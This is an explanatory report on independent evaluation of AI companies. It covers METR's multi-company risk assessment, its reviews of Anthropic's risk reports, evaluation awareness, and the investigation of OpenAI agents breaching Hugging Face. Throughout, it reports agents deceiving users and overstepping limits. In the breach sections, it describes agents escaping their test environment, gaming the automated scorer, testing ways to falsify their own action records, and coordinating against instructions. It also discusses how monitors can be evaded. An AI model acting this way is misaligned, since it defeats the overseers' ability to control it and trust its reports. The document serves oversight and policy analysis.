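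Most evaluations examine one model shortly before its release. METR had argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before then, according to its *Updates* page. An unreleased model may write code and run experiments on the company's systems for months, and the company may never release it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release an internal model it calls Model 2, so a check tied to release would never cover it. Assessing the whole company also covers facts that testing a model can't reveal, such as how many agents run at once, what systems they can reach and who checks their work. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

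METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. The risk is low if any one of these is missing. For example, a competent agent with bad aims may still fail if the company watches it closely.

### What METR found

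To assess the agents' capabilities, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of how they use agents. It found that agents did a significant amount of the companies' engineering. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

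To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It plotted each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how much it had done to conceal this. An agent that uses a password without permission and says so would score high on overreach and low on concealment. The scores would be reversed for an agent that stays within its permissions but reports invented results.

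Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. METR thought that monitoring the agents' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models had to reason in words to do hard tasks. It based this judgement on information about the models' design, four benchmarks that it ran with the reasoning switched off, and the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

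METR then asked whether agents could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. METR also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

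METR said only that such a deployment was plausible, and did not report that any had happened. The reassuring half of the conclusion is firmer, but it depends mainly on the agents' limited abilities. METR had not shown that the agents' aims were good, so the reassurance weakens as agents become more capable.

### The limits METR states

Any company could have left the pilot without public notice before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies that stayed could redact or anonymise unpublished facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

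METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it says that its need for good working relationships affected such choices. NPR adds that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that METR disclosed that some people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

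None of this makes the findings wrong, and the public report did not need the companies' approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits. But a regulator could not tell from the report which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation.

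### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In the pilot, METR gathered the evidence and built the argument itself. It has also reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, looking for weaknesses in the company's argument. The first of these, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), called the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible", and METR agreed.

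Later reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly presented its evidence clearly but had gaps in its analysis, and Anthropic revised the report. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence.

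Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. In it, the company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". METR reviewed two of the report's sections.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

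METR had far more access for its November review, which covered the section of Anthropic's risk report on automating AI research. Such automation is related to misalignment because faster research leaves less time to find a fault in one model before the next arrives. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

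The evidence came from a parallel investigation in which METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied between mid-August and late October. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The models had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that the main cause was help from AI.

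The estimate is rough, and METR's staff disagreed about parts of this. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. Even so, METR's Ajeya Cotra read the findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. Days later, Anthropic decided that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross it. Mowshowitz disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

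Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep research methods secret, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word about its most important disagreement with Anthropic.

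### Why good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims

A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, but no single test can show that a model has good aims. Similarly, a bank that watches a new cashier for a month can't be sure the cashier is honest, because a patient thief would behave just like an honest employee.

A model might behave well because it has the aims its developers intended, because it wants a high score, or because good behaviour currently serves some other purpose. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. So if a developer retrains a model and then catches it cheating less often, the model may have become more honest or just harder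 to catch.

Evaluators could set aims aside and simply measure how often a model misbehaves. Suppose they run 10,000 tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

p ≈ 0.0003

The clean record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides three by the number of tests. At ten million uses a day, the model could fail up to 3,000 times a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, the evaluators would need 30 million tests without a failure.

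This calculation assumes evaluators notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. It also assumes the tests are independent. If the evaluators wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, and the model reacts the same way to every rewording, they have in effect run only 100 tests. The bound is then about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

Many of those failures might be trivial, such as falsely claiming to have checked a spelling. But if a single failure could do irreversible damage, one a day would be far too many.

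The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. If they don't, running more of them won't help, because the failure rate can be low in one setting and high in another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of the tests.

### Evaluation awareness

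Evaluation awareness is a problem of construct validity, because evaluators want to know how the model behaves in general but may be measuring only how it behaves when it detects that it is being evaluated.

Companies report some figures in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In September 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it suspected it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists higher rates for 2026: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, but the passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives no percentage.

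Anthropic measured different things in 2025 and 2026, so the rise from 13% to 43% does not mean that awareness more than tripled. The 2025 figure counts remarks by the model. For the 2026 figures, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A transcript counts if it scores 6 or more, meaning the internal evidence connects the model's belief that it is in a test to a concrete choice. This method can catch awareness that the model never mentions, but it leaves out cases where the model notices the test and the judge finds no effect on its choices.

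Even the 43% figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. A model might behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks it to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect. Anthropic could estimate it by giving the model the same tasks in two versions, one obviously artificial and one realistic. If the model misbehaved in one of 1,000 artificial tasks and 20 of 1,000 realistic ones, the artificial tests would understate the problem twentyfold.

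Suppose a model recognises 4,000 of the 10,000 tests as tests and always behaves well in them. If the other 6,000 are a fair sample of real use, the upper bound rises only from 3 to 5 in 10,000. But a model will probably recognise some kinds of test more often than others. A scenario in which it could take control of its own servers looks much more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does. If the model recognises every scenario about seizing control, good behaviour in even thousands of them is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance.

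According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models act when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

### Later models and real stakes

An assessment that is accurate for the models it covers can also fail to apply to later ones. METR's conclusion in March relied partly on the companies' ability to monitor their agents' reasoning. The passage from OpenAI's system card that Mowshowitz quotes also says that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. METR's conclusion may therefore no longer hold, even if it was correct in March.

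Anthropic says one limitation of its August report is that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". METR's two reviews of that report appeared more than three months after the period it covers. Mythos 5.2 came out days after the second review.

A typical test lasts minutes or hours, so it can't show whether an agent would patiently pursue an aim over a year. Researchers could study one model for that long, but its developer would probably have replaced it several times by then, so the findings would mostly be about an obsolete model. Researchers also can't observe today how a model will behave once people give it far more responsibility.

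Some failures may appear only when the stakes are real. A power-seeking model might have no reason to act until it was likely to succeed. Evaluators can't safely give a model a real chance to take control, because if it did, the test would cause the disaster they were trying to prevent. They can simulate such a chance, but the model may recognise that it is fake.

A model can also be more dangerous when it misjudges the stakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Believing that nothing was real may have made them less careful, so the incidents are poor evidence of what the models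 would do if they knew the systems were real.

### Evidence from outside ordinary tests

One way to supplement ordinary tests is to study a model's internal activations, which may show signs that the model suspects it is being tested even when its answers don't. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed internal signals linked to this suspicion in Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. This suggests that the model's awareness of being tested had made those results look better than they should have.

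Identifying a model's goals is harder than detecting when it recognizes a possible test. In the auditing games, tools for analyzing activations found some hidden faults but also raised false alarms.

Developers can also make tests more realistic. In December 2025 OpenAI described taking past conversations with users, removing identifying details and having a new model write the next reply. The method showed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. These conversations are less likely to look like tests because they began as real ones. But few give a model a chance to do serious damage, so they reveal more about everyday dishonesty than about catastrophic risk.

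In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that Anthropic also recommends testing longer conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of the evaluations that give models internet access. That access made the tests more realistic, but it also meant they could hurt real people.

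Incident records avoid part of this problem, because they show what models have already done outside the evaluators' control. Anthropic found three of its four hacking incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed and that turned up while the company was gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

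No ordinary test suite is nearly that large. But the search looked for only one kind of incident, and many of the transcripts came from training and testing rather than from customers. Finding the four known incidents again is also a weak check on the search, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

Records like these support a limited conclusion about current models. Mallen told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs do not game their tasks for the sake of a very long-term goal. METR had reached a similar view in its pilot. This evidence can't rule out a rare aim that no model has yet had a good reason to act on.

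Each kind of evidence has gaps, so Anthropic combines them in a structured argument for safety. Its August report divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act harmfully without anyone noticing. Other claims cover the harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about, the chance that it has missed something severe, and the safeguards that would limit the damage.

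The layout shows reviewers which step they would have to challenge. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that affects their behaviour everywhere. It supports this with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic says each kind on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

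The four kinds of evidence provide less assurance together if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, and each kind of evidence is three times as likely if the model has no such misalignment. Four independent kinds would cut the chance to about 0.3%. But if evaluation awareness had misled Anthropic about both its earlier models and its current ones, some of the evidence would be counted twice. In the extreme case, all four kinds would count as only one, and the chance would be about 8%.

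Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its argument, and it had Claude review the assessment. Claude may well spot errors in the reasoning, but its approval can't be relied on while its own aims are in doubt. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company concedes objections without changing its conclusions. Readers could judge more easily whether that is fair if Anthropic said in advance how much evaluation awareness, or what kind of incident, would make it raise the risk above "low".

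## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. On 29 July, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its San Francisco offices to study what the agents had done. The investigation concerned harm that had already happened, whereas METR's earlier assessments had mostly concerned harm that agents might cause.

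### What OpenAI allowed

The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI at first agreed to two days. After each of the first two visits, the researchers told OpenAI what was unclear or missing in the data, and OpenAI invited them back. They spent six days there in total. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, and they stayed until ten each night.

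METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, answers seven questions agreed in advance: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them to misbehave. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement left out three questions that METR thinks such an investigation should cover: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

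The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, but nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. It excluded both related incidents going back to May and the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

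About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the breach and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't put the model back in the same situation to test whether it would do the same thing again or what change would have stopped it.

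OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The exceptions include some context about how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR's statement can't cover information its researchers never saw.

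As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. As in its study of the four companies, concern for its relations with developers influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. METR also didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Relying on AI to read the records

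About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

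The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and picked out extracts for the researchers to check. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack.

Some of the analysis was wrong. One AI agent missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took some time to notice such errors and expect that others remain. The AI also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, its summary of a plainly deceptive action did not make the deception clear. Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", and Wijk told The New York Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

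METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis. The researchers saw no sign of lying but weren't confident they would have caught it. The model had already cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as unwanted, and it was now analysing those agents' records. A future investigation could have another developer's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts. If that model were an open one running on OpenAI's own computers, the records would not have to leave the company. A second model would not catch errors that both models make, but it would help show whether one had misreported the records to protect similar models.

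These doubts apply less to the number of messages, which comes from counting records, than to findings about why the agents acted, which depend much more on the AI's interpretation. To check how complete their transcripts were, the researchers traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the messages.

METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said publicly in July that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, yet over 90% of those already active on a shared message board quickly joined in.

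### OpenAI's own report and the warnings it missed

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day. At 38 pages, it was less than half as long as METR's and described the agents' behaviour in less depth, but it covered the whole period from May to July. It also described the attack on OpenAI's own systems, in which agents read nearly 1,000 stored passwords and access keys, as Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg.

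The company had several chances to react before the attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on 11 July:

- On 26 May, an internal team noticed agents communicating with one another and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but those on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and added protections, then resumed hacking evaluations two days later.

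OpenAI admitted that, with hindsight, some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It said the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood at the time why the agents' communication was significant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

For a regulator, this may be the most important part of either report, because it concerns whether OpenAI can control its models once something goes wrong. But it relies on the company's own account. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, including the claim that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers.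 An outside investigator with a broader mandate could have asked who knew about the May warning and why the June evaluation continued.

### Whether the terms were too narrow

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the outside investigation covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the attack on OpenAI's own systems was probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. His criticism carries some weight because Redwood's chief scientist took part in the investigation.

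In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site for weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* (2026) reported activity on other websites. METR had estimated that only a small minority of the communication about the Hugging Face attack took place outside the channels it studied. That estimate may well be right, but it doesn't cover what agents did in other weeks.

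Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had withheld anything from the investigators and why it had limited the dates. He also asked for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. He argued that independent audits should be mandatory.

The best argument for the investigation is METR's report, which The New York Times called the most comprehensive account of the incident so far. No law required OpenAI to let outside investigators in, and without their visit the public would have had to rely mainly on the company's version. METR praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked.

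OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the return visits, but they also show how inadequate the original terms were. On the first visit, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the much larger set on their last visit, and Cotra said they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the final day. If OpenAI had held them to two days, it could still have announced that outsiders had investigated, and readers would have had a less complete account without knowing what was missing.

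OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use the experience to better support future investigations. It has since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, recognises four kinds of incident:

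- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, resulting in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

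A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack.

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth category could apply. In a July paper for the Institute for Law & AI, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's conditions. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to complete their tasks. Increased catastrophic risk seemed the hardest condition to meet, because the breach was far removed from an event that kills dozens of people.

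METR's findings a month later strengthened the case for deception. Some agents had developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of these methods. However, whenever the agents explained why they wanted to falsify records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. A lawyer could still argue that they were cheating on a test rather than subverting OpenAI's monitoring, and the findings do not show whether catastrophic risk had increased.

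California's AI law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, so this exclusion alone probably would not have exempted the breach. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials nevertheless said the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

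Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law makes a company determine whether a model deceived it, or whether the danger has grown, before it has to report. Often the company can't tell without an investigation, which the report should prompt. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. By contrast, three of the four triggers in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, including loss of control of a model, require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

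Even if SB 53 had covered the breach, it might have added little. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, two weeks after it told the public. The law requires little more than the date and a short summary, and companies file their reports confidentially, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains. A lower reporting threshold could have made much more difference. If the unauthorised internet access that staff noticed on 26 May had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 10 June, a month before the attack.

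*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. According to GovAI, the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation even when a company reports an incident, as OpenAI did.

In October, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that, the next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. At the end of November, however, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

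### Air-accident inquiries as a model

A government that learns of an incident through reporting still needs someone to find out why it happened. Shortly before its researchers went to OpenAI, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says the investigators would need to run the models involved, recreate the situation, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also train versions of a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

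METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Its six days at OpenAI were closer to the narrower kind. The difference matters when a company decides what to fix, because if OpenAI blocks the route its agents used but its training has rewarded cheating, the agents are likely to look for another route.

Arnold and Llerena want the government to be able to compel such an inquiry. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The board can demand evidence, speak to employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. An airline can't limit the investigation to the last hour of a flight and exclude earlier maintenance warnings. The AI body would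 open an investigation only after clearly defined triggers and would protect some confidential information.

METR's proposal has much the same aim as an air-accident inquiry, but it relies on voluntary cooperation, so a company could still refuse or narrow the scope. AI investigators could learn some things that aviation investigators can't, because they can put copies of a model in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. The lack of access to OpenAI's main model is therefore a serious loss. But AI accidents are easier to miss or hide than plane crashes. A company may not notice that its agents have broken into something, or may choose not to disclose it, so an AI accident board would depend on good monitoring and reporting rules.

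Some experts worry that tougher rules would make companies less open. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, said the worst outcome would be for companies to hide problems because they feared punishment or a forced shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compared AI incidents to product recalls, where the company sometimes knows about a defect that customers and regulators can't see.

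This is a good argument against punishing a company simply for reporting, but a weaker one against requiring every company to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. OpenAI's disclosures led a senator to question it, while a rival that kept a similar incident secret would have faced no questions. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could let companies anonymise and combine some reports, and allow more time for incidents that don't need an urgent response. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed containment failures. Meta has since reported one, but outsiders can't tell whether the remaining companies have had none or have not disclosed them.

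## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach had six days in OpenAI's offices and could return only if OpenAI invited them. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to host embedded evaluators on a more lasting basis. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic has since given one team nearly the same access as an employee, while OpenAI has signed four narrower agreements.

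### From the September pledges to the autumn agreements

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

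Six days later, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators could do things other evaluators can't. They could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to employees directly, which would help them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But the post acknowledges that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

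The White House accord of 29 September didn't set any either. It describes four layers of control. The company supplies the first two by monitoring its models and having an internal team check the monitoring. The third is an outside auditor or evaluator, and the fourth is a board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. According to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An evaluator could therefore give a good report to a company whose controls work as intended but were designed to do too little.

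President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The accord was still a change of attitude for the administration. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often want to slow AI development. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

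As of 5 October, less than a month after Amodei's essay, both companies were still privately negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position with some evaluators.

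### The terms at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Its six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

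The architecture is the most important of these for an evaluator because it could affect whether a model's written reasoning reflects how the model works. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds it because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

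METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. If Anthropic deleted a graph, METR could tell readers that its conclusion depended on the graph and that it considered the deletion unreasonable. Readers still couldn't check the conclusion, but they would know which evidence was missing.

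Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides get used to working together. This is understandable when an evaluator has never handled such secrets, but it gives inexperienced evaluators less freedom than others to criticise the company.

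It is uncertain how narrow the redactions will be. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote, in the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, that this study was separate from the embedded programme, so its terms may have been looser. But the embedded team will have the same difficulty whenever it studies whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

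### The terms at OpenAI

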